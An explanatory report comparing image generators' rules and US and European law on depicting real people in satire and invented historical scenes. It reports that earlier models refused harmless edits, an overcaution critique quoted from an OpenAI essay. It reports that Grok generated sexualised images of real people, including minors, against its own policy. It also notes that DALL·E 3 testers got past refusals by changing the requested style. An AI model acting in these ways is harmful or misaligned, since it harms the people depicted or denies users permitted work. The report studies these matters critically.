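# How image generators should handle real people in satire and in altered history

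## What has to be decided when someone asks for a picture of a real person

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, or prompt. Most of the widely used ones can also alter photographs. They learn from very large collections of captioned pictures, in which famous people appear so often that a name in the prompt is usually enough to produce a recognisable face. People use this to mock politicians and to illustrate pasts that never happened, and some use it to deceive. Whoever runs a generator therefore needs a rule about which pictures of real people it will make. The rule has to work automatically, because there are too many requests for a person to read each one. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, by OpenAI's own count, its tools alone make more than 3 billion images a week.

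### From the prompt to the picture

In a chatbot such as ChatGPT, a language model receives the user's message, either calls the image generator or declines to, and often rewrites the request before passing it on. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the safety document for an earlier generator, describes how the company used this step to remove names. A request for "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" reached the generator as a request for "a political leader" on the same beach. An early version of the model still sometimes drew a recognisable public figure, even from a phrase as vague as "a famous pop-star".

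A generator can also fail to produce a person's face from a name alone. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that the Tow Center at Columbia University tested six generators on fifteen well-known people. Grok and Meta AI both attempted Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, but neither got him right, presumably because his fame was too recent. Uploading a photograph avoids this problem and also lets users depict neighbours, colleagues and former partners whom no model has learned to draw. Live web search, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) lists among the model's new tools, may also help generators depict newly famous people.

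The company can stop or change the picture at three points: the request, the model's response, and the finished image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes checks on the text and any uploaded photograph before generation, and on the result before the user sees it. In between, the model can refuse, or it can make a changed version of what the user wanted (an altered completion), such as a cartoon instead of a photograph. Training can change this behaviour a good deal. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0 to turn forbidden requests into harmless ones. It found that, before any filtering, 6.7% of that mode's images broke the rules on prompts written to provoke forbidden pictures, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode.

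The request contains the user's words and perhaps a stated purpose, but only the finished image shows whether the face is recognisable and whether the scene could pass for a photograph.

Until 2025 the large companies mostly avoided the question by keeping real people out of their images. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 removed names, blocked those on certain lists, and checked its output for famous faces. In a test with 500 artificial prompts asking for public figures, none of the resulting images contained one. Midjourney, a popular independent generator, began blocking pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in March 2024 (O'Brien, 2024, *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*). In March 2025 OpenAI began to allow pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out. By that October Google's Gemini was also making realistic pictures of Biden, Trump and Taylor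 Swift. OpenAI's video app Sora was stricter and generally required a person's permission first, but the company has since closed it, and it has been unavailable since 26 April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026, *Creating with Sora safely*).

### The terms

A *likeness* is a recognisable depiction of a particular real person, whether photographic or drawn. A sketch of little more than Theodore Roosevelt's glasses and teeth can be one. The European Commission (2026), in its guidelines on labelling AI-made content, asks for a high level of similarity, judged by the subject's distinctive features, but not an identical copy. The guidelines cover when a professional user must attach a label, not what a generator should refuse, but they are useful here because they include worked examples very close to the hard cases.

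A *public figure* is a person widely known through office, work or fame, such as a senator or a film star, whose public conduct is open to comment. American libel law recognises degrees of fame. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the Supreme Court distinguished people with "pervasive fame or notoriety" from people who have stepped into one controversy, and ruled that a prominent attorney was not a public figure. On that approach, a campaigner against a local dam is open to comment about the dam but not about her marriage. OpenAI chose not to sort people this way. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour there, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that the company did not want to judge who was "important enough", and so offered an opt-out list to anyone its models could depict.

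*Satire* uses exaggeration, irony or ridicule to criticise a person, group or practice. The Commission's example is an altered image of a politician in a scene that plainly mocks a policy he supported. *Parody* is a comic imitation of a recognisable person, work or style. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was parodying Trump when he posted AI images in the style of Trump's own social media posts. The two overlap, but the Supreme Court distinguished them in a copyright case. Parody has to mimic an original to make its point, while satire "can stand on its own two feet", as quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia. A parody of a news photograph therefore has to look something like a news photograph, and the better the parody, the more easily a stranger will mistake it for the real thing. Satire and fabrication can also be grouped together for convenience. OpenAI's published test results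 for Images 2.5 have a leftover category that includes both "religious satire" and fabricated or compromising depictions of real people.

An image has *deceptive realism* if a reasonable viewer could mistake it for a record of something that happened. Sharpness and detail are a poor guide to this. The Commission treats photorealism as making an image more likely to be a deep fake, but not as decisive, since the setting and audience also count. DALL·E 3 refused many of its testers' requests for misleading photographs or produced unconvincing results, but the testers got round this by asking for a different style. In one example, a grainy black-and-white security-camera shot of a handcuffed man leaving a burning building, the poor quality makes the image believable.

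The maker doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, so a joke that people take for news also qualifies. According to the Commission, a picture that wouldn't fool a reasonable viewer may still qualify if it would fool children or older people who are a foreseeable part of the audience.

A *historical counterfactual scene* shows a past that didn't happen, such as an event with a different outcome or a person somewhere they never were. WBHM's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* describes several such clips, including one made by Sora users in which Martin Luther King Jr. changes his "I Have a Dream" speech. These scenes may or may not deceive viewers. The Commission's definition of a deep fake includes people and events that "could have plausibly existed", which covers a realistic but invented past. It does not cover a cartoon made from an existing image of a historical event.

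### Whose interests are at stake

A picture can harm the person it depicts by ridiculing them or by making people believe something false about them. A generator's rule can give these harms very different weights, and probably should. A jury treated them separately when the evangelist Jerry Falwell sued over a parody of him in *Hustler* magazine. It found that nobody could reasonably take the parody for actual facts about him, but still found in his favour for emotional distress, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*. The Supreme Court later overturned the second verdict. Objecting to a picture also takes work. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article in the University of Miami Law Review, criticises OpenAI for leaving individuals and the estates of the dead to search the internet for misuse and then ask for its removal.

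The person asking has competing interests, such as criticising someone powerful, teaching a class or making a friend laugh. Jang's essay is the fullest defence of these interests from inside a company. She wrote that broad restrictions always feel safest, but that they undervalue small everyday uses because each use has to outweigh a hypothetical worst case. OpenAI had a commercial reason to like that conclusion. Her point about lost uses still holds, because people hear about harmful pictures in the news but don't notice the cartoons that nobody could make.

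Later viewers see the image without the prompt, and often without the caption or the joke, so it can affect them badly even if the person depicted agreed to it. In autumn 2025 Andrew Cuomo, running for mayor of New York, released an advertisement with AI-made scenes of himself driving a subway train and washing windows high up. He had obviously agreed to it, and he was not trying to convince anyone that the scenes were real. Anika Collier Navaroli, a Columbia professor who used to work in content moderation, nevertheless told Columbia Journalism Review that such videos normalise something that will be "really bad" when used maliciously. It is uncertain how much harm this does. The same article acknowledges that deepfakes did not play a large part in the 2024 election, and raises a vaguer worry that synthetic pictures pollute the information people rely on.

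The last consideration is the public record, the photographs, footage and documents people later use to work out what happened. A false picture can damage it without injuring anyone alive, even if everyone who first saw the picture knew it was invented. The Commission's guidelines seem to reflect a similar concern. Under them, a deep fake that is both informative and creative is treated as informative, and realistic Holocaust scenes posted on public social media do not qualify for the lighter labelling meant for art and satire. That example mentions no identifiable person whose reputation could suffer.

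### Four requests

These four prompts put the interests in different combinations:

- **A.** A newspaper-style cartoon of a sitting president as a toddler on a throne.
- **B.** A photorealistic news picture of a named candidate taking an envelope of cash.
- **C.** A photograph-style Abraham Lincoln reading a smartphone at Gettysburg.
- **D.** A "1963 press photograph" of Martin Luther King Jr. at a friendly meeting with a segregationist governor, a meeting that never took place.

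The simplest filter only compares each prompt with a list of names. Microsoft's Bing Image Creator behaved much like one in 2023. It blocked "Julius Caesar petting a cat" but accepted "Caesar", and it blocked Stalin but allowed Genghis Khan, according to 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?*. Microsoft said only that it was taking a "measured approach" and might block prompts that did not look harmful. Midjourney's election block was just as blunt. A test request for Trump and Biden shaking hands at the beach triggered a warning, and a second attempt triggered an abuse alert, according to South China Morning Post's *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump*.

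A filter like this treats B and D as the same kind of prompt. Each combines a famous name with ordinary words (an envelope, a meeting, a photograph), and neither mentions blood or nudity, which a list of forbidden words might catch. If both names are on the list, the filter blocks both pictures, along with the candidate opening her post and King at the Lincoln Memorial. If neither name is there, both pictures go through. But they are worrying for quite different reasons. B makes a living person look guilty of a crime in the middle of a campaign. D involves no accusation of a crime, and King is dead, but it falsifies where two men stood in a political struggle.

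A cartoon of the president as a toddler looks easy to approve because no sensible viewer will take it for a record of a real event and because the genre is so old. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* traces the genre back to an early cartoon of George Washington as an ass, and credits such drawings with a real effect on public debate. The president may hate the cartoon, but an office-holder's dislike of ridicule is a very weak objection. A few changes would make the decision harder. A photorealistic version would look like a real small child with the president's features, and checks meant to protect children might block it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) named photorealistic pictures of public figures who are minors as something OpenAI would try to block. Sexual content would rule the picture out. A real newspaper's masthead might also rule it out, since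 readers might believe that the paper had published the cartoon. If the president has joined an opt-out list, somebody has to decide whether an office-holder may use it against critics.

The cash envelope picture is a problem mostly because it looks like a news photograph, which implies that a camera was present. If a court had already convicted the candidate of taking the bribe, the accusation would be true, but the picture would still be false because no such photograph exists. The Commission calls the first question truthfulness and the second authenticity. Turning the scene into an obvious caricature, with an envelope the size of a car, would bring B much closer to A. The candidate's consent would remove the harm to her but not the harm to voters. A user's assurance that the picture is satire helps much less, because people who see the image outside the chat won't see the assurance. In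 its examples, the Commission likewise counts a politician in a scene "clearly meant to criticise" as satire, but excludes images that merely imply celebrities did things they never did.

The smartphone in the Lincoln picture shows that it is fake, and no living person's reputation is at stake. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, the model should also follow a user who specifies a person's attributes, even when the result is historically inaccurate. That instruction concerned demographic traits such as race, but the same reasoning applies to a prop. Still, the joke depends on a single object. The Commission's examples of scenes too absurd to mislead, such as dragons and elephants driving cars, are ones anyone can recognise as impossible. To recognise an anachronism, a viewer has to notice the object and know roughly when it was invented. If someone replaced the phone with a folded sheet of paper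 or cropped it out, the result would be a plausible new photograph of Lincoln at Gettysburg, and a caption announcing its discovery in an archive would complete the deception.

The King photograph contains no joke or anachronism, and the prompt specifies a false date and origin. Checks for hatred or violence would not flag it, since two men being pleasant to each other is not offensive on its face. Only someone who knows what the governor stood for and that the meeting never happened would see the harm. Drawing the scene in charcoal would change the decision, and so might a line of text inside the picture saying that it is invented, if it isn't cropped out. A novelist or a history teacher could have a good reason to want the scene, but would not usually need it to pass for a press photograph. The wishes of King's family might also count. If the two men had met, the picture would be a reconstruction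 of a real event, which is a smaller falsehood, but the words "1963 press photograph" would still be untrue.

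## What the main image generators allow

OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta, Midjourney and Adobe all publish rules that bear on requests like these four. Most of these rules list what users must not do, which can differ from what the software refuses to make. Midjourney warns users in its undated *Community Guidelines* that a prompt can get past the automatic block and still break the rules. Much of the companies' disagreement over A to D comes from their objecting to different things. OpenAI is mostly concerned with images that pass as authentic, Google with users who intend to deceive, Midjourney with offence as well as deception, and Adobe with whether it has the commercial rights.

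### OpenAI's change of March 2025

OpenAI dropped its general block on public figures on 25 March 2025, when it added image generation to its GPT-4o model. In an addendum to the model's system card, it said adult public figures would get the same safeguards as people in realistic photographs that users upload for editing. OpenAI would try to block violent, hateful and erotic images of them, and others that broke its policies, and public figures could ask not to be depicted. OpenAI said the change would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

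The addendum also loosened other rules that matter to satirists. OpenAI would generally allow violence in artistic or fictional images, but aimed to block photorealistic graphic violence. It would allow hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral settings. It admitted that it found bullying hard to tell from self-deprecating humour, because some abuse is apparent only to its target. In such borderline cases, it chose to be more permissive than it had been with DALL·E and to learn from what users did.

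Joanne Jang argued for all this in an essay the same week, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She wrote that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, partly because after every launch they discover good uses they had never imagined, including some that seem obvious in hindsight. She also argued that a company's discomfort is a poor guide to harm. An earlier model had refused requests to make a person in a picture heavier, or to make someone's eyes look more Asian, which implied that there was something offensive about being heavy or Asian. Jang concluded that OpenAI should stop refusing whole sensitive subjects, focus on preventing real-world harm, and expect to revise the policy as it learned. She made an exception for minors, where the company chose to be more cautious.

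This is a good argument against refusing pictures for bad taste, such as the toddler president. It is much weaker for the cash envelope, where the objection isn't about taste. It also leaves somebody at OpenAI as the arbiter of what counts as real-world harm, and the opt-out list gives a veto to the person depicted, who often dislikes the satire.

The main objection to the change is that it moves the burden to the people depicted. A film star who had to do nothing under the old rule now has to learn that the list exists, decide whether she wants to be on it, and apply. BGR, a technology news site, objected at the time to how easily ChatGPT could now make deepfakes. A reader commenting on Jang's essay asked what the policy meant for people who are not public figures, a question the essay hardly addresses.

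OpenAI's own addendum partly supports the objectors. In it, the company decided to refuse any request for a picture in the style of a living artist, without the artist having to apply, but gave actors' faces no such automatic protection. The difference may be defensible, since public debate needs politicians' faces more than painters' styles, but OpenAI said only that it wanted to be conservative while it learned how artists used the tool.

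The burden objection was raised again in July 2026, when Meta launched an image tool called Muse Image. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), Instagram account holders had to opt out if they did not want their pictures used, and they were not notified when a user made an image of them. J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen complained that people's faces had become "raw material for someone else's AI experiment". The talent agency CAA asked Meta to make protection the default, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA posted instructions for opting out, as Tubefilter (2026) reported. Meta then withdrew the feature, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed*. The objection was stronger here than against OpenAI, because Meta's feature affected ordinary account holders whose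 faces are of no public concern.

OpenAI chose the opposite default, permission first, for its video app Sora, and described it in the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) six months after the GPT-4o addendum. That default did not cover the dead, who cannot opt in. After complaints from Martin Luther King Jr.'s family, OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting dead public figures but let their representatives ask for removal, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). OpenAI kept the consent requirement in its last published account of the Sora rules, which Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* dates to 23 March 2026, and users who uploaded pictures of people had to attest that those people had agreed. Developers could still use Sora after the app closed,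 but OpenAI scheduled their access to end on 24 September 2026, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

### OpenAI's rules in late 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This clause comes close to banning deceptive realism, and it does not cover obvious caricature. Other clauses prohibit harassment, defamation, non-consensual intimate content, impersonation and political campaigning. The campaigning ban applies whether or not an image is deceptive, so a candidate's staff would break it by making an honest cartoon of their opponent, while a voter who made the same cartoon for fun apparently would not.

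OpenAI names no exception for satire or art. It can grant exceptions to particular partners for particular uses, but that doesn't help someone who wants to make a joke quickly. Most satire doesn't need an exception because the likeness clause is narrow, but a parody that imitates a news photograph does.

Uploaded photographs come under a stricter rule. In *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), last updated that July, OpenAI told users not to edit an image of any real person without that person's explicit consent. Read literally, this forbids users from uploading a press photograph of a senator and asking for a caricature, although they can get much the same caricature by typing the senator's name. OpenAI presumably meant to protect private individuals such as classmates and former partners, but the rule makes no exception for public figures.

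OpenAI warns in its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, dated 8 September 2026, that the model's greater realism could produce more convincing deepfakes, including political ones, which it treats as violations of its usage policies. The leftover test category puts "religious satire" beside compromising depictions of real people, and OpenAI's note describes everything in it as something that "should be protected against". The parody of Jerry Falwell might well have fallen into this category. The note is loosely worded, since it also lists religious figures, and OpenAI can hardly consider every picture of a saint harmful. It describes test prompts and is not a rule for users. Still, a grader who took it literally would count a cartoon mocking a television preacher as a safeguard failure, even though OpenAI had cited satire eighteen months earlier as a reason for loosening its policy.

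### xAI and the limits on Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok presented itself as less restrained than its competitors. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested in its report on OpenAI's 2025 change that xAI's looser rules might be pushing OpenAI to keep pace. The policy that xAI (2025) put into effect that January was very short. It left people free to use the service "as you see fit" so long as they were good humans, obeyed the law and did no harm. It prohibited pornographic likenesses, defamation and violations of privacy or of the right of publicity, which is a person's right to control commercial use of their name and face. It also told users not to mislead people about where an image came from. It contained nothing specific about public figures or elections.

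In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs those people had posted of themselves. The researcher Genevieve Oh analysed the images Grok posted over 24 hours and counted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Some of Grok's pictures showed minors in minimal clothing. xAI's policy prohibited sexualising children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026), so the rule was adequate in those cases, but Grok broke it. The edits of adults exposed a gap in the policy's wording, because a picture of a woman in a bikini is not clearly pornographic.

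X first restricted image editing to paying users, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Those users could still make the same pictures. On 14 January 2026 the company announced that it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The block applied to both paying and non-paying users. A separate limit on generating pictures of undressed real people applied only where such pictures are illegal, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026).

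The written policy has since become much more specific. xAI's rules now appear under the name SpaceXSI, and the version that took effect on 14 August (SpaceXSI, 2026) prohibits undressing real people or altering their image to place them in an intimate or sexual context. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, first captured that clause on 12 July. The policy also prohibits deceptive impersonation, fabricated records and evidence, and portraying a person in a "false light", an American legal term for giving a misleading and highly offensive impression of someone. It no longer includes the words "as you see fit", and it still has no exception for satire and no rule about elections.

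The January restrictions covered only undress, not invented scandals in which everyone is clothed, so the later clauses matter much more for requests like B. Enforcement has also lagged behind the promises. Grok's website was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women months after xAI's pledge, and they disappeared soon after inquiries to the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

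### Google, Meta, Midjourney and Adobe

Most of the rules on misleading content in Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (last modified 17 December 2024) depend on the user's purpose. Google prohibits impersonating an individual, "living or dead", without explicit disclosure and in order to deceive. It is the only one of the six companies to mention the dead in a rule of this kind. It also prohibits misleading claims about democratic processes when they are made in order to deceive.

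The same policy prohibits "the insulting of others", which would rule out most political cartoons if Google enforced it to the letter. In a closing paragraph, however, Google says that it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Satire fits fairly easily within these exceptions, but Google does not commit to making them, so a user cannot know beforehand whether a particular cartoon qualifies. When Google announced the text, it also mentioned journalistic uses and said that its enforcement would not change.

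Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, which are undated, contain no rule about likenesses or public figures. Someone whose face appears in a Gemini picture can complain through a form, which requires a personal Google account and a selfie to prove identity. If the complaint succeeds, Google may restrict the account of the person who made the picture, but the form can't be used to get the picture taken down. An estate can't use the form because it can't provide the selfie.

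Meta's help pages deal more with permission than with content. Meta says on a page updated in November 2026 that users can generate "certain public figures", which it does not list, and that it labels the results. Another page, *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*, describes a consent system for people who have stored their likeness in Meta's apps. They can limit its use to themselves, to some or all mutual followers, or allow everyone to use it. They can also delete pictures that include them, even unpublished drafts. Users can also upload and edit a photograph. The help pages mention no consent step for this, though Meta's general Community Standards apply. During the Muse Image dispute, Meta told reporters that its tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people.

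Midjourney has the strictest wording on offence. It prohibits prompts that are "inherently disrespectful", pictures of real people that could be used to harass or defame them, and "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures". It also prohibits images made for political campaigns or to influence an election, which affects satirists because many of them want to influence elections. These rules apply in private as well as in public, and Midjourney says it may act against users who violate only their spirit.

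Adobe's image generator, Firefly, depicts a public figure only if pictures of that person are available for commercial use on Adobe Stock, the company's picture library, according to an Adobe help page (2024). Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) bars AI-made pictures that name a real person from the library, even as editorial material, although the library may accept a photograph or conventional illustration of the same person. Adobe's general guidelines of 15 May 2026 prohibit impersonation, violations of privacy or publicity rights, and deceptive content that could lead to real-world harm (Adobe, 2026).

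### The rules side by side

In the last four rows, "unsettled" marks an answer that depends on something the company has not written down.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Meta AI | Midjourney | Adobe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Date of rules** | Nov 2026; photo guidance July 2025 | Dec 2024; Gemini guidelines undated | Aug 2026 | Help pages, Nov 2026 | Undated | May 2026; Firefly help page Sept 2024 |
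| **Public figures** | Adults, unless they opt out | No rule against | No rule against | "Certain" figures | Yes, unless offensive or harmful | Only those cleared for commercial use on Adobe Stock |
| **Editing uploaded photos of real people** | Only with explicit consent | No specific rule | Yes, but not into intimate or sexual scenes | Yes | Yes, but not to offend, deceive or harm | No specific rule; privacy and publicity rights apply |
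| **Exception for satire or art** | None | Art, at Google's discretion | None | None in help pages | None | None |
| **Photorealism treated differently** | Yes, if it could confuse authenticity | No | No | Not in help pages | No | No |
| **Elections** | No campaigning or interference | No misleading claims meant to deceive | No specific rule | Nothing in help pages | No campaign images or attempts to influence a result | No specific rule |
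| **Sexual content** | No non-consensual intimate content | Nothing explicit | No sexualised real people | No sexual images of real people | No adult content | No pornography or explicit nudity |
| **The dead** | Not mentioned | Named in the impersonation rule | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in help pages | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| **Left unsaid** | Whether realistic parody is allowed | When an exception applies | How satire relates to "false light" | Which public figures | What counts as offensive | Which public figures |
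| **A. Toddler president** | Allowed, unless he opts out | Unsettled | Allowed | Unsettled | Probably barred | Probably unavailable |
| **B. Cash envelope** | Barred | Barred if meant to deceive; otherwise unsettled | Barred | Probably barred | Barred | Barred |
| **C. Lincoln's phone** | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Unsettled | Probably allowed | Probably unavailable |
| **D. King and governor** | Unsettled, leaning to barred | Barred if meant to deceive; otherwise unsettled | Probably barred | Unsettled | Unsettled | Probably unavailable |

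### The four requests under the written rules

Only OpenAI and xAI have wording that clearly allows the toddler president cartoon, though it should be the easiest of the four cases. It satisfies OpenAI's likeness clause because nobody will think it authentic, and it makes no factual claim that could be defamatory or put him in a false light under xAI's. Under Google's policy, the cartoon is an insult that may or may not qualify for an artistic exception. Midjourney's ban on inflammatory pictures of public figures seems to cover it, since it would inflame the president's supporters. Whether Meta allows it depends on whether he is one of its "certain" figures. Adobe's Firefly probably can't draw him, because it excludes editorial material, which normally includes photographs of a sitting president.

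The companies nearly agree about the cash envelope, but for different reasons, so a change in the facts could change some of their answers. If a court had already convicted the candidate of taking the bribe, the picture would no longer be defamatory, and Meta would lose most of its stated reason for blocking it. OpenAI's reason would still apply because the photograph would still be inauthentic, and so would xAI's clause on fabricated evidence. Google's rules on deception depend on purpose, so a user who sincerely means the picture as satire may not be breaking them, even though strangers will still be fooled. If the user asks instead for an obvious caricature, with an envelope the size of a car, OpenAI's likeness clause no longer applies, but Midjourney would probably still object on grounds of offence or election influence.

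Most of the main image generators would probably allow a picture of Lincoln with a smartphone. OpenAI's likeness clause depends on consent, which Lincoln cannot give, so the answer depends on whether the phone is enough to stop people mistaking the picture for a real photograph. It probably is, and OpenAI has named historical and satirical uses among the benefits of its policy. Google would object only if the user meant to deceive, and nothing in xAI's or Midjourney's rules seems to apply. Adobe is the likely exception. Its library does not accept pictures that name real people for commercial use, so Firefly probably can't produce Lincoln's likeness.

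None of the six has a rule specifically about false pictures of the past, which makes the King photograph the hardest to place. OpenAI's likeness clause would cover it if "someone" includes a dead man, and the company's warning about political deepfakes also weighs against allowing it, but OpenAI welcomes historical uses. Google's rule does name the dead, but it would allow a history teacher who discloses that the picture is invented and forbid a hoaxer who uses the same picture without disclosing it, and the generator has only the prompt to tell them apart. Midjourney prohibits misleading recipients about an image's source, which mostly governs what happens after the picture is made. The protections Meta described probably don't cover the photograph, because a friendly meeting is neither violent nor sexual, and hardly defamatory in the ordinary sense. xAI's wording fits best, because it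 forbids users to falsify or fabricate records and evidence, and a "1963 press photograph" of a meeting that never happened is a fabricated record.

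## What the law forbids, protects and requires

The companies' own rules are mostly stricter than the law. Legislation usually applies to the person who publishes an image or the site that hosts it, and only a few statutes cover the generator. American and European law also protect many of the pictures that Midjourney or Google prohibit from government restriction, but a company can usually still refuse to generate them.

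| | Person who makes or posts the image | Generator | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US defamation law** | Liable for false factual claims made with fault | Unsettled | Usually immune |
| **US right of publicity (state law)** | Liable, mainly for commercial uses | Unsettled; Tennessee reaches some tools | Courts disagree |
| **Take It Down Act (US)** | Commits a crime by publishing intimate images without consent | No duty as maker | Must remove them within 48 hours |
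| **NO FAKES Act (US bill, not law)** | Would be liable | Depends on the final text | Would have to remove unlicensed likenesses |
| **California's election deepfake laws** | AB 2839: unconstitutional, per a 2025 ruling | Not covered | AB 2655: overridden by federal law, per a 2025 ruling; the state has appealed |
| **California AI Transparency Act** | No duty | Must label its images, if it has enough users | Duties for large platforms begin in 2027 |
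| **EU AI Act, Article 50** | Professional users must disclose deep fakes | Must mark its output | No duty |
| **UAE media rules** | Needs official approval first | Not mentioned in the official warning | Must not circulate false or misleading material |

### Parody and defamation in the United States

In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a public figure cannot win damages for emotional distress over a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact and the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The parody in question copied a Campari advertising campaign in which celebrities described their "first time" with the drink. It had Jerry Falwell describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse, and it carried a small-print disclaimer at the foot of the page that it was not to be taken seriously. Falwell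 lost because the jury had found that nobody could take the parody for actual facts.

Falwell wanted the Court to treat outrageous satire differently from other satire. The Court refused, because jurors would then punish whatever they found distasteful. Midjourney's ban on "offensive or inflammatory" pictures of public figures is lawful, since Midjourney is not a government. But the ban has the same weakness, because its meaning depends on the taste of whoever applies it.

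The "actual facts" test gives much less protection to a picture that looks like a photograph, because its appearance implies that the event happened. Courts apply the test from the standpoint of a reasonable reader, not the most gullible one. In *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court protected a newspaper's invented story about a six-year-old jailed over a book report, although some readers had believed it. The judges could consider the whole article, including its absurd details, and the paper's irreverent reputation, whereas a generated image often circulates without such context.

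To win a defamation case, a person must generally show that someone published a false factual claim about them, that the claim hurt their reputation, and that the publisher was at fault. Public figures must prove, as Falwell had to, that the publisher knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Private people usually need to prove only carelessness, which is a good reason to take more care when generating images of them. The dead have no claim, and their families can't normally sue on their behalf.

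It is unclear how far any of this applies to the company whose model made the picture. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against a radio host. The court found that the journalist who received the text could not reasonably have taken it as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about errors and what he already knew. It also found that OpenAI was not at fault. But this was one trial court's ruling, and it concerned text that one man read and did not believe. A company would find it much harder to win a case over a fake photograph that thousands of people believed.

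Websites that host images have a stronger defence than the generators that make them. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. It covers information provided by someone else, so a generator, which composes the picture itself, has a weaker claim to it. In August 2026, however, a federal appeals court ruled that Meta could not immediately appeal a decision denying it this immunity. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that sites will now face longer and costlier lawsuits. To avoid them, a host may prefer to delete a borderline cartoon.

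American law allows many false pictures that don't defame anyone. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the case of a man who lied about winning the Medal of Honor, the Supreme Court held that falsity alone does not remove the First Amendment's protection. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (Munshi, 2025) quotes the law professor Marc Blitz, who considers deepfakes "presumptively protected" under that ruling but thinks governments can still regulate some of them. *Alvarez* was about spoken lies, and a court could decide that a convincing fake photograph does more damage, but legislators can't expect a blanket ban on false pictures of the past to survive.

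### The right of publicity

Even a flattering picture can infringe the right of publicity, because that right concerns commercial use, not reputation. *Forgiveness Before Permission* notes that most, but not all, states recognise some version of the right.

California's courts use a transformative-use test, set out in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), to separate art from merchandise. Saderup had drawn the Three Stooges in charcoal and sold the drawing on T-shirts. The state's Supreme Court considered whether the likeness was raw material for something new or was "the very sum and substance" of the work. Saderup lost because his drawing, though skilful, added nothing to the three men's likenesses. Two years later the same court ruled for a comic-book publisher that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into villainous half-worms.

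Turning a photograph into a drawing is not enough to avoid legal trouble. If a user asks for a photograph of a film star and the system produces a faithful cartoon instead, the picture is less deceptive, but printing it on mugs could still violate the star's commercial rights. Exaggeration and a new setting help much more. A cartoon of a president as a toddler seems much closer to the half-worm characters that the California Supreme Court protected in *Winter v. DC Comics* than to the realistic drawing of the Three Stooges that it declined to protect in *Comedy III v. Saderup*.

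In some states the right of publicity continues after death, for 70 years in California and 40 in New York. Georgia's Supreme Court recognised such a right in 1982, in a case that Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate and others brought against a company selling plastic busts of him. These rights mainly concern merchandise and advertising, and states generally leave room for news, history and satire, so an estate cannot block every picture. The opt-outs that some companies offer estates go further than most of these laws require.

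Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is unusual because it applies to toolmakers. It creates liability for distributing software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission. That wording probably covers an app built to imitate one singer but not a general image generator. Section 230's immunity for hosts has an exception for intellectual property claims, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether the exception includes state publicity rights.

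### The NO FAKES Act

Congress has considered replacing this patchwork with a national right. *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NO FAKES Act would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness, and that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026. *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that online platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed.

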